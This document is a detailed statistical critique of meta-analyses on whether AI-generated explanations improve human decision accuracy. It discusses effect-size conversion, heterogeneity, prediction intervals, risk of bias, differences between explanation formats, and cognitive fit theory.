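A standard deviation of 10 points is a reasonable middle value. In the 11 comparisons from 2022, the standard deviations range from 4.8 to 12.1 points. A newer experiment, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), assigned 110 people to five versions of an AI that differed mainly in how well its confidence tracked its correctness. The standard deviation of accuracy within each group was 11 to 14 points before people saw the AI's advice and 6 to 10 points afterward. The later figures are the relevant ones, because everyone in the advice-only condition has seen the advice. A standard deviation of 15 points is therefore probably too high for most of these experiments, and the true gain is more likely to be below 0.9 points than far above it.

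Guyatt notes that it can be hard to decide which standard deviation to use. *Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses*, a guide to presenting pooled results, also warns that standardized effects mislead when the spread differs between trials. The spread clearly differs in the 2022 data, where the largest standard deviation is two and a half times the smallest.

The 2022 data can be used to check whether this distorts the conversion. Averaging the 11 raw differences, with the same weights as before, gives a gain of 0.8 percentage points, while multiplying the pooled effect of 0.07 by 10 gives 0.7. These are close enough that the choice of units is not a serious worry, at least for those experiments.

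The standard deviation measured for a new system also depends on the length of the test, because scores vary more on a short test. Testing users on 10 cases may give a standard deviation of 15 points and therefore a predicted gain of 1.35 points from explanations, while testing the same users and system on 100 cases would give a smaller predicted gain. It is safest to use a standard deviation from tests about as long as those in the pooled experiments.

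Some individual experiments have found larger gains than the conversion suggests. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions both with an AI's advice alone and with advice plus explanations. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching melanomas and recognizing harmless lesions, was 79.9 percent with advice alone and 82.7 percent with explanations. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

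The researchers report this 2.8-point gain as an effect size of 0.29. They appear to have divided the gain by the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is about 9.7 points. Dividing by the standard deviation of the dermatologists' scores, the method the two meta-analyses use, gives about 0.25. The study's confidence intervals imply that the scores had a standard deviation of 10 to 12 points, so the assumption of 10 is also fairly accurate for specialists. This study would not qualify for either meta-analysis because the same dermatologists worked under both conditions.

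Haag's synthesis accepts only feature attribution, examples, and counterfactuals or anchors, so it also excludes explanations in ordinary sentences, like those a language model writes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), such explanations made people follow correct advice more often, 74.6 percent of the time instead of 69.9. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, these rates would raise accuracy by about three points with an AI that is right three quarters of the time, and by about one point with an AI that is right half the time. The researchers caution that the result doesn't show people getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, language-model explanations did not improve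 accuracy, and fewer participants outperformed the AI when the explanations were designed to persuade.

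## How firm the average is and how widely results vary

The average added effect of explanations is about 0.09 standard deviations, but results from single experiments can differ widely from it. In the 2022 data, one comparison has an effect of −0.55 and another 1.36. Someone who wants to add explanations to a particular system needs to know how far the effect there might be from the average, and whether the average itself would change much if a few experiments or analysis choices had been different.

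### Measuring the variation

Heterogeneity is the variation between experiments beyond what chance would produce. Meta-analysts often describe it with I², the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't account for:

I² = (Q − df) / Q

Q is the sum of squared distances used to calculate τ², and df is the number of comparisons minus one. For Schemmer and colleagues, I² is (23.24 − 10) / 23.24, or 57 percent. For Haag's 2026 synthesis, it is (133.48 − 67) / 133.48, or 50 percent. Both are moderate by the usual conventions.

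I² depends on the size of the experiments, as IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016) point out in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, so it doesn't show how large the differences between effects are. Even trivial differences give a high I² when the experiments are huge, because chance then plays almost no part in the results. If the experiments are tiny, I² can be zero although the true effects are far apart.

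The variance of the true effects, τ², doesn't have this problem, but its estimate can be very uncertain. In the 2022 data, the estimate of τ is 0.27, but the confidence interval for τ² runs from 0.01 to 0.54, so τ could be between about 0.1 and 0.7.

A prediction interval turns τ² into something more useful, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar experiment should fall 95 percent of the time:

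prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier slightly above 2 that grows when there are few comparisons. The 2022 interval works out as follows:

1. Square the standard error: 0.116² = 0.0135.
2. Add τ²: 0.0737 + 0.0135 = 0.0872. The square root is 0.295.
3. Multiply by t, which is 2.26 for 11 comparisons: 2.26 × 0.295 = 0.67.
4. Go that far to either side of the average of 0.07. The result is about −0.59 to 0.74.

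Schemmer and colleagues report the same interval. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the interval runs from a loss of six points to a gain of seven. IntHout and colleagues also use these quantities to estimate how often the true effect would be negative, meaning that explanations reduce accuracy. For the 2022 data, this would happen in about 40 percent of similar experiments.

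Haag's text gives I² but no prediction interval. The published figures are enough for a rough one, if one pretends that all 68 comparisons are equally precise and so have equal weight:

1. The standard error is the average divided by its t-value: 0.09 / 2.39 = 0.0377.
2. With equal weights, the squared standard error is the total variance of the effects divided by 68. The total variance is therefore 68 × 0.0377², or about 0.097.
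3. I² is 50 percent, so about half of that variance is real. This makes τ² about 0.048 and τ about 0.22.
4. The interval is 0.09 ± 2.0 × √(0.048 + 0.0014), or about −0.35 to 0.53.

This approximation gives every comparison equal weight and does not appear in the article. The comparisons differ in size, so the interval could easily be off by 0.05 or more at either end. Only a much larger error would change the conclusion that the average effect is probably positive but the true effect of explanations would be negative in about a third of similar settings.

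I² depends strongly on sample size. If every experiment had ten times as many participants and the true effects stayed the same, I² would rise from 50 to about 91 percent, but τ would still be 0.22.

Prediction intervals that include zero are common in other fields too. IntHout and colleagues examined 479 medical meta-analyses with a statistically significant average and some heterogeneity, and the prediction interval included zero in 72 percent of them. They warn that the interval assumes the true effects follow a bell curve, and that it applies only to settings like those already studied. Studies of AI explanations have mostly tested laypeople making quick yes-or-no decisions online, so the interval is a weaker guide to a hospital where the same doctors use a system for years.

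### The two extreme results of 2022

The largest loss and the largest gain in the 2022 data both come from small experiments, and in both cases the figures in the synthesis don't fit the statistical tests in the original article.

The loss of 0.55 comes from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020). They paid 300 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk four dollars each to judge 50 cases, after 10 practice cases, and told them after every decision whether it was right. Half did the reoffending task and half the income task, with three groups of 50 in each.

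This experiment is informative because the researchers, the website, the number of cases and the method of generating explanations were the same for both tasks, yet the effect was −0.55 for reoffending and +0.28 for income. The material differed in two ways that might matter. The income records had 12 facts per person and the reoffending records had 7, and the AI was right 84 percent of the time on income but 69 percent on reoffending.

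Alufaisan and colleagues found no significant difference between any two groups in the reoffending task, with all p-values above 0.75. For the income task, the p-value for adding explanations was 0.28. The −0.55 therefore seems to be weaker evidence of harm than its confidence interval of −0.95 to −0.15 suggests.

The published test is stricter than the one behind the interval. It corrects for multiple comparisons and uses the spread of scores across all six groups, but these differences don't explain the conflict. A similar test on the figures in the 2022 synthesis gives a p-value of about 0.27 for income, almost exactly the published result, but about 0.1 for reoffending. The 3.9-point loss in the synthesis is therefore probably too large. A p-value above 0.75 would fit a loss of at most 1.5 points, an effect of about −0.2.

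The error may have come from reading a graph. The original article states an exact average for only one of the six groups, the unaided people in the reoffending task, and shows the rest in a bar chart.

One result suggests that explanations made decisions less accurate. In the reoffending task, 10 of the 50 people who saw only the AI's advice were more accurate than the AI, compared with 3 of the 50 who also saw explanations. Those numbers are small enough that chance could have produced the gap.

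The gain of 1.36 comes from the insulin experiment by van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021). Forty-five people without diabetes decided whether an imagined patient about to eat needed a higher or lower insulin dose than usual. They saw facts such as hours slept, planned exercise and the temperature, along with advice from a made-up system. In 18 learning trials, they found out after each decision whether it was correct, so they could notice when the system was wrong. They then made 30 decisions that counted towards their score. The system was right in two thirds of the cases.

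Each group had only 15 people, and because the synthesis splits the advice-only group, the estimate of 1.36 is based on comparing 15 people with 8. Its confidence interval, 0.40 to 2.32, is too wide to distinguish a modest benefit from a very large one.

The original test is again less favourable, as Van der Waa and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the three groups (p = 0.19). The averages and standard deviations in the 2022 synthesis would give a p-value of about 0.01. The averages would fit the published test if the standard deviation were about 12 points instead of about 7. The effect of showing similar cases would then be about 0.65, with an interval that includes zero.

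The same experiment gives firmer evidence that both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice significantly more often, whether or not it was right. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so a poor explanation algorithm can't be why accuracy didn't clearly improve.

These two comparisons account for about two thirds of Q, the heterogeneity statistic, in the 2022 data. If the reoffending effect is really −0.2, and the insulin effects are 0.65 for similar cases and 0.40 for rules, Q falls from 23 to about 10, which is what chance alone would produce. The estimated τ² then drops to zero, and the average becomes 0.05, with a confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.18.

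The corrected values are guesses, and 11 small comparisons cannot show that explanations work equally well everywhere. IntHout and colleagues note that an estimate of zero heterogeneity is usually very uncertain and unlikely to be exactly true. Still, the 2022 prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74 is probably too wide. The 2026 synthesis provides better evidence that effects vary. Its Q across 68 comparisons is twice what chance would produce, although Haag reused some of the 2022 figures for articles that appear in both.

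### Removing experiments from the average

Haag checked the 2026 average by recalculating it many times, leaving out one result each time. The average stayed between 0.08 and 0.10, so no single result is responsible for it.

This is reassuring but unsurprising. With 68 comparisons, each has a weight of about 1.5 percent, so removing one that is 0.7 above the average would lower the average by only 0.01. A harder test would remove whole experiments, since some of them supply several comparisons. The article also doesn't give the confidence interval for each recalculation. An average of 0.08 with the same standard error would have a lower limit of about 0.005, so statistical significance is more fragile than the average itself.

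Haag then removed the five comparisons that were furthest from the average relative to their precision. The average rose slightly to 0.10, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.16, and I² fell from 50 to 15 percent. Haag concludes that a few unusual conditions cause most of the heterogeneity, and that results are otherwise fairly consistent.

The check shows that the average doesn't depend on a few extreme results, but it is less convincing as evidence that results are consistent. Haag's cut-off was two standard errors. If the effects follow a bell curve, about three of 68 would fall beyond it anyway, which is not many fewer than the five that did. Cutting off the ends of any distribution makes the rest look more uniform, so it would be a mistake to promise a hospital or a bank the narrower range. Haag suggests that the five results reflect differences in context but doesn't examine those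 differences, so a designer can't tell whether a new system would be one of the exceptions.

The same rough method gives a prediction interval of about −0.09 to 0.29 for the 63 remaining comparisons. Even this optimistic estimate includes some settings where explanations make decisions slightly less accurate.

Another worry is that researchers may leave unfavourable results unpublished. If small experiments get published mainly when they find a benefit, the small experiments in a meta-analysis will show larger effects than the big ones. Egger's test checks for this pattern by fitting a line:

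effect = a + b × standard error

If b is zero, small and large experiments find similar effects on average. Haag found a b of 0.27 (confidence interval −0.54 to 1.07, p = 0.52) and concluded that selective publication is unlikely to have distorted the result.

The interval is too wide to support that conclusion. At its upper limit of 1.07, an experiment with a standard error of 0.3 would overstate the effect by about 0.32, more than three times the pooled average. Even at the central estimate of 0.27, the same experiment would overstate it by 0.08. The interval is also compatible with small experiments finding smaller effects than large ones, so the test gives no reason to think that the average is inflated, but it can't rule that out.

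Egger's test also can't detect selection unrelated to an experiment's size. For example, a team could try three accuracy measures and report only the best one, whether it had 50 participants or 500. But results that show no benefit do get published in this field, and some of the best-known articles are about explanations that failed to help, so publication bias may be milder here than in fields where null results are hard to publish.

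### Experiments with a higher risk of bias

The most worrying of Haag's checks concerns the quality of the experiments. Haag rated all 33 with RoB 2, a standard tool for judging randomised trials. It asks about five possible sources of bias: how researchers assigned people to groups, whether anything went wrong after assignment, missing data, how they measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. Haag rated 17 experiments as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns, and 4 as high risk. The added effect of explanations differs between these groups:

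| Risk of bias | Added effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 0.02 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | below 0.01 |

The p-value for the difference between the three groups is 0.02. Without the high-risk experiments, the average falls to 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15 and a p-value of 0.06.

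Weak methods could plausibly inflate the effect. For example, researchers might drop careless participants after assigning them to groups. If explanations make the task longer and more tedious, more people in the explanation group may become careless and be dropped. Those who remain would then be more diligent than the people in the advice-only group, and would score higher even if the explanations were useless. The ratings are not enough to tell whether this happened. The high-risk experiments may also have used different tasks or better explanations, and there are only four of them, supplying nine comparisons.

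One row of the table contains an error. Its interval, −0.04 to 0.25, includes zero, so the p-value should be above 0.05, and the interval suggests about 0.13. The interval is probably correct, because the same table has a similar problem elsewhere. For experiments with some concerns in the comparison with unaided people, it lists a p-value below 0.001 next to an interval that includes zero, while the text of the article gives 0.06. The 0.11 estimate should probably not be treated as statistically significant, although Haag treats it that way.

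Haag describes a clear trend in which effects grow with the risk of bias. However, the difference between 0.05 and 0.11 is well within chance, so the evidence for the trend comes from the high-risk experiments. Haag's 2024 workshop paper found effects of 0.07 for low risk, −0.02 for some concerns and 0.38 for high risk. The order of the first two groups was reversed, but the high-risk experiments again had by far the largest effect. This isn't independent confirmation, since the later synthesis extends the earlier one.

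Under the RoB 2 rating tool, an experiment normally gets a rating of "some concerns" if the researchers didn't publish their analysis plan in advance. But Haag rated such experiments as low risk if this was their only problem, because few researchers in the field publish plans.

That is a reasonable way to keep the ratings informative, since otherwise nearly every experiment might be in the middle group. But it makes the low-risk label less strict than it sounds. Without a plan, no one can check whether the researchers chose their analysis after seeing the results. The article doesn't report how many ratings changed, so the 0.05 and 0.11 might be different under the standard rules. The average of 0.07 would stay the same, because Haag's decision only moved experiments between the two lower ratings and the 0.07 includes both.

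As a single estimate, 0.07 is better than 0.09. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 0.07 is a gain of 0.7 points, and the interval runs from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 1.5.

### Several comparisons from one experiment

All these intervals treat the comparisons as independent, although Haag's 68 comparisons come from at most 33 experiments. If an advice-only group has, by chance, weak participants, every explanation compared with it will look better than it is. And if explanations don't help people judge toxic comments, three versions tested on that task will probably all fail.

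Both syntheses split the advice-only group when several explanation groups share it, which handles the chance error well. Suppose an experiment has two explanation groups and one advice-only group, all the same size. Splitting the advice-only group makes each comparison less precise, by just enough that the average of the two comparisons has the correct standard error.

Splitting does not account for comparisons that share a task. The toxic-comments experiment in the 2022 data supplies three comparisons with a weight of 8.1 each, or 24 out of a total of 74. The dog-breed experiment had about as many participants but supplies one comparison, with a weight of 11.6. If Schemmer and colleagues had combined the three toxic-comments groups into one, the experiment's weight would have been about 11. Testing three formats instead of one more than doubled the experiment's influence on the average,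 although it covers only one task.

A three-level model handles this by splitting the true variation into two parts:

observed effect = μ + u + w + ε

As before, μ is the average true effect and ε is the chance error. The term u is how far an experiment is from the average, and all comparisons from that experiment share it. The term w is how far one comparison is from the others in its experiment. The model estimates separate variances for u and w. If comparisons from the same experiment tend to agree, u has most of the variance, and a second comparison from that experiment adds little new information to the model. Analysts still have to split the shared group or specify how strongly the chance errors are correlated, because the extra level doesn't account for that correlation.

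Haag describes an ordinary random-effects model without this extra level. The rough figures from earlier, about 0.048 each for the true variance and the chance variance, show what adding it might change. If all 68 true effects are independent, the squared standard error is (0.048 + 0.048) / 68, which gives the standard error of 0.038 that Haag's result implies. If comparisons from the same experiment share one true effect, the true variance averages out over only 33 experiments, so the squared standard error becomes 0.048 / 33 + 0.048 / 68 and the standard error rises to 0.047.

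The confidence interval for the average of 0.09 would then start just below zero instead of at 0.01. If half the true variance is between experiments and half is within them, the interval would start at about 0.004. Some of the 33 experiments have no advice-only condition, so fewer than 33 contribute to the average and the interval would be a little wider.

A three-level model could also change the average, because it would give less weight to experiments with many comparisons and more to those with one. The average would fall if the experiments that tested many explanations found larger effects than the rest, and rise if they found smaller ones. Haag offers the dataset on request, so other researchers could fit the model.

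## Splitting the effect by explanation format

Explanation format might account for some of the variation between experiments. Highlighting words explains a prediction very differently from showing similar cases, and an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations could combine one format that works with others that don't.

Haag split the comparisons with advice only by format, first in the 2024 workshop paper and again in the 2026 article:

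| Format | Effect, 2026 | 95% interval | Effect, 2024 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.18 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | 0.18 | −0.43 to 0.80 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.04 to 0.39 |

Haag concludes that explanation format does not systematically affect accuracy. In 2026, only feature attribution has an interval that excludes zero, but the difference between the formats is not statistically significant (p = 0.49). The ranking is also unstable, since a designer who followed it would have avoided attribution in 2024 and chosen it in 2026.

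### Why a significant result doesn't make attribution the best format

A significant result is easier to get with more data, and attribution has far more data than the other formats. Of the 27 articles listed in Haag's appendix, 23 have an advice-only group. Nineteen of those tested attribution, seven tested examples, and six tested counterfactuals or anchors, with some testing more than one format.

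The widths of the 2026 intervals imply standard errors of about 0.04 for attribution, 0.10 for examples and 0.12 for counterfactuals. If all three formats had the same true effect of 0.09, then with these standard errors attribution would be significant about 55 percent of the time, examples 14 percent and counterfactuals 12 percent. Haag's pattern, with only attribution significant, would occur about 40 percent of the time, more often than any other. The pattern is therefore very weak evidence that attribution is better than the other two formats.

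The intervals for examples and for counterfactuals both contain the whole interval for attribution. The data are compatible with examples helping more than attribution, or with examples doing harm. Still, comparing intervals by eye isn't a reliable test, because two intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference is significant. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. For attribution and counterfactuals:

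1. Subtract the effects: 0.11 − (−0.02) = 0.13.
2. Take half the width of each interval, which is 0.085 and 0.235. Square both, add them, and take the square root: √(0.0072 + 0.0552) = 0.25.
3. Go that far to either side of the difference. The result is −0.12 to 0.38.

The same calculation gives −0.18 to 0.26 for attribution minus examples. Both intervals include zero.

Haag's test compares all three formats at once, using a version of the Q statistic that measures how far the three averages are from their common average, relative to their standard errors. If the formats were equally good, Q would be about 2 on average, one less than the number of formats. Haag's value is 1.43, so the formats differ slightly less than they would on average by chance alone. With three groups, the p-value is e^(−Q/2) = e^(−0.715) = 0.49.

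The test could easily have missed a useful difference between formats, so a p-value of 0.49 doesn't show that they are equally good. The test would have an 80 percent chance of reaching significance if attribution beat examples by about 0.32 standard deviations, or counterfactuals by about 0.36. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is more than three points, several times the average benefit of explanations. If the true difference were 0.1 standard deviations, the chance of detecting it would be only about one in eight.

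The groups also mix different kinds of explanation. Three of the roughly nine comparisons in the counterfactual group tested rules instead: the income and reoffending tasks by Alufaisan and colleagues, and one version of the insulin task. Their effects in the 2022 data were 0.28, −0.55 and 0.59, so the group's estimate of −0.02 is weak evidence about counterfactuals in the strict sense. The attribution group includes highlighted words, heatmaps over photographs, and charts of which facts mattered most.

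### Text and tables in the 2022 data

Haag also split the comparisons with unaided people by explanation format. In these comparisons, the differences between formats were significant (p < 0.001), but Haag says this can't settle whether format matters. The quality of the AI's advice varied between experiments, and a format will look good if researchers happened to test it with a helpful AI.

Schemmer and colleagues also based their 2022 split by data type on comparisons with unaided people. The effects were 0.72 for text (confidence interval 0.50 to 0.93) and 0.01 for tables (−0.24 to 0.26). The difference is significant (p < 0.0001), but all of it could come from the AI's advice rather than the explanations.

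The tasks in the two groups make this a serious concern. In seven of the eight comparisons with tables, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or violate the terms of their pretrial release, so the result for tables is mostly about predicting what defendants will do. The eighth is the income task, and its effect of 0.78 is higher than the average for text. All three comparisons for toxic comments, which are text, have negative effects.

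The text group includes 14 comparisons from Bansal and colleagues. In their beer-review task, the group that saw a prediction with only a confidence score had an effect of 1.19 over unaided people, while the four groups that also saw explanations had effects between 0.55 and 0.95. These effects therefore depend little on explanations, and a comparison with unaided people doesn't measure the value of adding them.

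The 11 comparisons from 2022 that have an advice-only group allow a fairer split. With the same weights as for the overall average of 0.07, the effect is 0.08 for tables and −0.03 for text, so the large advantage for text disappears. The text figure comes from a single experiment on toxic comments, which is too little evidence to conclude that explanations work better on tables.

### Cognitive fit theory

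Haag uses cognitive fit theory to explain why no single format works best. The information-systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed the theory in 1991 to reconcile conflicting experiments on graphs and tables. According to the theory, people solve a problem by building a mental picture of it from the task and the information in front of them. If the form of the information suits the task, they can use it directly. If not, they have to convert it first, which takes effort and causes mistakes. For example, a line graph makes it easy to see whether sales are rising, but a table is better for looking up the exact figure for March.

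The theory implies that an AI explanation helps when its format matches the mental work of the decision. A counterfactual may do little for someone sorting cases quickly, because they have to imagine a different case to use it, but it might be useful to someone exploring how a system behaves. If each format fits only some tasks, its average effect over many tasks could be close to zero, and the averages for different formats could be similar.

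This is plausible, but Haag didn't test it. To test it within the meta-analysis, someone would need to rate how well each explanation fits its task, without knowing the results, and then check whether better fit goes with larger effects. In a new experiment, researchers could predict which of two formats would work better on each of two tasks, then randomly assign people to a format on each task. The results would support the theory if the better format changed with the task as predicted.

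The theory looks more like an interpretation of a known result than a prediction. Although Haag introduced it before the results in the 2026 article, the 2024 workshop paper had already found no difference between formats, and there Haag suggested only that explanations may need more tailoring to the user and the case. Unless fit is rated in advance, the theory can also explain almost any result, because whichever formats worked can be said afterward to have fitted the task.

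Studies also rarely measure the mental effort that the theory depends on. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, searched 2,814 publications and found 17 on how explanations affect mental effort, only five of which tested it. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive…*, a 2025 user study, likewise reports that research on AI-assisted decisions rarely measures mental effort.

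### Experiments that compare formats directly

The best evidence on format comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different explanations of the same advice, because the task, the AI and the kind of participant are then the same for every format.

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) is one of the larger studies. The researchers recruited 480 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 80 in each of six groups. Each person read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and guessed what share of readers would find each one toxic, choosing from four ranges. The correct answers came from 54 other people who had rated each comment. The researchers chose many comments that the AI had misjudged, so that participants couldn't improve just by agreeing with it. The AI was right on only 37.5 percent of the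 comments.

Three groups saw the AI's prediction with different styles of highlighting:

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 10.2 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction, all toxic passages highlighted | 52.4% | 10.0 |
| Prediction, most toxic passage highlighted | 52.6% | 10.7 |
| Prediction, toxic keywords highlighted | 51.8% | 9.9 |

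The sixth group saw highlighting without a prediction and got 51.4 percent right. No style of highlighting made people significantly more or less accurate than another. Keywords chosen by a much simpler program than the one making the predictions worked about as well as the other highlights. The one clear benefit was speed, because seeing a prediction slowed people down and highlighting all the toxic passages removed the delay.

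Carton and colleagues designed the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference, so it could have missed a two-point difference. It also wasn't a strong test of the three highlighting styles, which looked almost the same on about half the comments because the AI judged those comments non-toxic and highlighted little or nothing in them.

The researchers suggest that highlighting may have failed because it helps people find the insult in a comment, which most can already do. Predicting how others will react to it is harder. This is a more specific version of the cognitive fit argument, and it implies that an explanation of why a comment might offend should do better. *BiasX* (2023) provides some support. In its experiment with over 450 participants, short written explanations helped content moderators recognise subtly toxic comments. But the participants and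 comments were different from those in the highlighting experiment, so the written format may not explain the better result.

Herm found much larger differences between formats. In that study, 271 future physicians worked with X-ray images of possible COVID-19 patients and up to five kinds of explanation: which parts of the image mattered, why the AI had not given a different answer, what change would have altered the answer, which other images were similar, and how the AI works overall. The kind of explanation strongly affected mental effort, performance and time. According to Haag's summary, people performed better and reported less effort when the explanation showed why the AI gave its answer, or why it didn't give another, than when it described how the AI works overall or what change would have altered the answer.

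Herm used cognitive fit theory to predict that explanations requiring less effort would lead to better performance, so this evidence is closer to a test of the theory than Haag's. But the study used only one task, so it can't show that the best format depends on the task. The formats that did well may be easier to use for any task.

Herm's study suggests that Haag's categories are too broad. Haag's feature attribution category includes both explanations of why the AI gave an answer and explanations of how the AI works overall. Herm found that the first kind worked considerably better. If that is true more generally, combining them could hide a real effect of format.

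Another problem with the theory is that Haag uses it to explain why showing the important parts of the input helped with X-rays but not with toxic comments. Both tasks involve sorting cases into categories, so the theory needs to specify in advance which feature of a task makes the difference.

Herm's study isn't among the 27 articles in the meta-analysis. Seven of those articles did compare two or more formats with advice only, and Haag's summaries of them show no consistent winner:

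| Task | Formats compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edible mushrooms | Attribution, examples | Examples did best |
| Everyday objects and dog breeds | Attribution, examples | Depended on the task |
| Anti-Asian hate speech | Attribution, counterfactual | Attribution did better |
| Reoffending and forest cover | Attribution, examples, counterfactual | A form of attribution did best on both |
| Loan repayment | Attribution, counterfactual | No significant difference |
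| Insulin dose | Examples, rules | No significant difference |
| Neurological disorders | Attribution, examples, counterfactual | No consistent benefit |

This agrees with the pooled result. Counterfactuals never came first, but only four of the articles tested them, which is too few to rule them out. Another experiment, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), is harder to classify. It compared six kinds of explanation with no explanation in 286 people. Haag reports that feature importance raised accuracy and counterfactuals didn't, whereas the researchers emphasise the benefits of counterfactuals in their abstract. They also measured outcomes such as trust, which may explain the difference.

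The experiment on objects and dogs is the most informative of the seven, because the researchers tested the same formats on two tasks. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed people a photograph, the AI's label for it and a confidence score, and asked whether the label was correct. About 160 people judged everyday objects and animals, and another 160 judged dog breeds. Each person was randomly assigned to one format, with at least 30 people per format. The researchers scored 30 answers from each person.

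| Added to the label and confidence score | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heatmap, GradCAM method | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap, Extremal Perturbation method | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar images raised accuracy by 3.6 points for everyday objects and lowered it by 4.5 points for dogs. These effects are about 0.50 and −0.41 standard deviations. Their average is about 0.05, close to Haag's pooled estimate of 0.07 for examples. This average would be a poor guide to either task because it combines a fairly large benefit with a fairly large loss.

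The better format also changed with the task. Similar images beat the GradCAM heatmap by 3.5 points on everyday objects but lost to it by 3.4 points on dogs. With about 32 people per group, the confidence interval for that seven-point swing runs from roughly 1 to 13 points. Cognitive fit theory predicts this kind of pattern, but these two formats are only one of several pairs that one could pick out after seeing the results.

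A simpler explanation is that the effect of the three similar images depends on whether people know enough to check them. The images always came from the category the AI had chosen. If the AI calls a parrot a lorikeet, most people can compare it with three real lorikeets and notice a mismatch. But if it confuses two similar breeds of dog, three photographs of the wrong breed may just make the mistake look convincing.

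The heatmap of the most prominent object is a useful control because it came from a separate program and contained no information about how the AI had reached its answer. People did about as well with it as with the GradCAM heatmap on both tasks, so the GradCAM heatmap probably gave them little insight into the AI's reasoning.

Even on a single task, the ranking of explanation formats depends on which cases are tested. Nguyen and colleagues used test images that the AI had labeled wrongly two thirds of the time, many of them altered to fool it. When they used only unaltered images and weighted them by how often each kind occurs in practice, accuracy on everyday objects was 84.8 percent with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8 percent with a heatmap. Heatmaps therefore appeared to improve accuracy by as much as four points, although they had seemed nearly useless on the deliberately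 difficult set.

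## Comparing experiments with and without explanations, and the role of feedback

The direct estimates of what explanations add, 0.07 and 0.09 standard deviations, come only from experiments with an advice-only condition, which many experiments lack. Researchers can include the rest by measuring how much better or worse people did with an AI than some baseline, such as people working alone. They then compare the average result for AIs that explained their advice with the average for AIs that didn't.

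This brings in many more studies, but the two sets of results can come from entirely different experiments, so random assignment no longer makes them alike. The difference between the averages has two parts:

apparent effect = added effect of explanations + effect of other differences between the experiments

A hypothetical example shows how large the second part can be. Suppose explanations always add two points, but researchers who study explanations happen to use stronger AIs:

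| Percent correct | Experiments with explanations | Experiments without |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90 | 70 |
| People alone | 65 | 65 |
| People with AI | 82 | 70 |
| Difference from people alone | +17 | +5 |
| Difference from the better-alone baseline | −8 | 0 |

Explanations seem to add 12 points when the baseline is people alone, but to subtract 8 when it is whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. Both figures are wrong, solely because one set of experiments had better AIs. When the two baselines give opposite results, the AIs may therefore have differed in quality.

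### Explanations in the 2024 synthesis

The best-known comparison of this kind is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023 and narrowed 5,126 papers to 74, with 106 experiments and 370 effects. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI, but it didn't need an advice-only condition. They also included many experiments that Haag's criteria would exclude, such as those in which the same people worked under several conditions or gave numerical or open-ended answers.

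On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better-alone baseline, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Whether the AI explained its output made almost no difference:

| | Against people alone | Against the better-alone baseline |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 0.65 | −0.21 |
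| Difference | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The averages in this table come from the preprint. The published article reports the same overall results and also concludes that explanations made no significant difference on either baseline. The two differences have the same sign, which gives little indication that the AIs with explanations were much stronger or weaker than the others.

These figures are much too imprecise to contradict Haag's small positive estimate. Vaccaro and colleagues also compared AIs that showed a confidence score with AIs that didn't. The averages against the better-alone baseline were −0.12 and −0.29, each with a confidence interval of about ±0.2. If the averages for explanations are about as precise and we treat them as independent, the difference of −0.04 has an interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.25. Haag's 0.09 is well inside that interval, and so is a benefit more than twice as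 large.

The estimates are imprecise because the experiments differ so much. The true effects in the 2024 data have a standard deviation (τ) of about 1.1 against the better-alone baseline and about 0.6 against people alone. In Haag's direct comparison, τ is only about 0.2, because both groups in an experiment share the same task and AI. If each experiment tested only AIs with explanations or only AIs without, researchers using the better-alone baseline would need about 2,300 experiments of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.09. They would need nearly 800 of each kind if they used people alone as the baseline.

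The actual analysis is somewhat better than that, because some experiments, including those by Bansal and colleagues, tested the same AI with and without explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues used a three-level model that groups effects by experiment, so their single estimate draws partly on these comparisons within experiments. But it also includes differences between unrelated experiments. Estimating the two separately would be more informative, and someone could do this with the existing public data.

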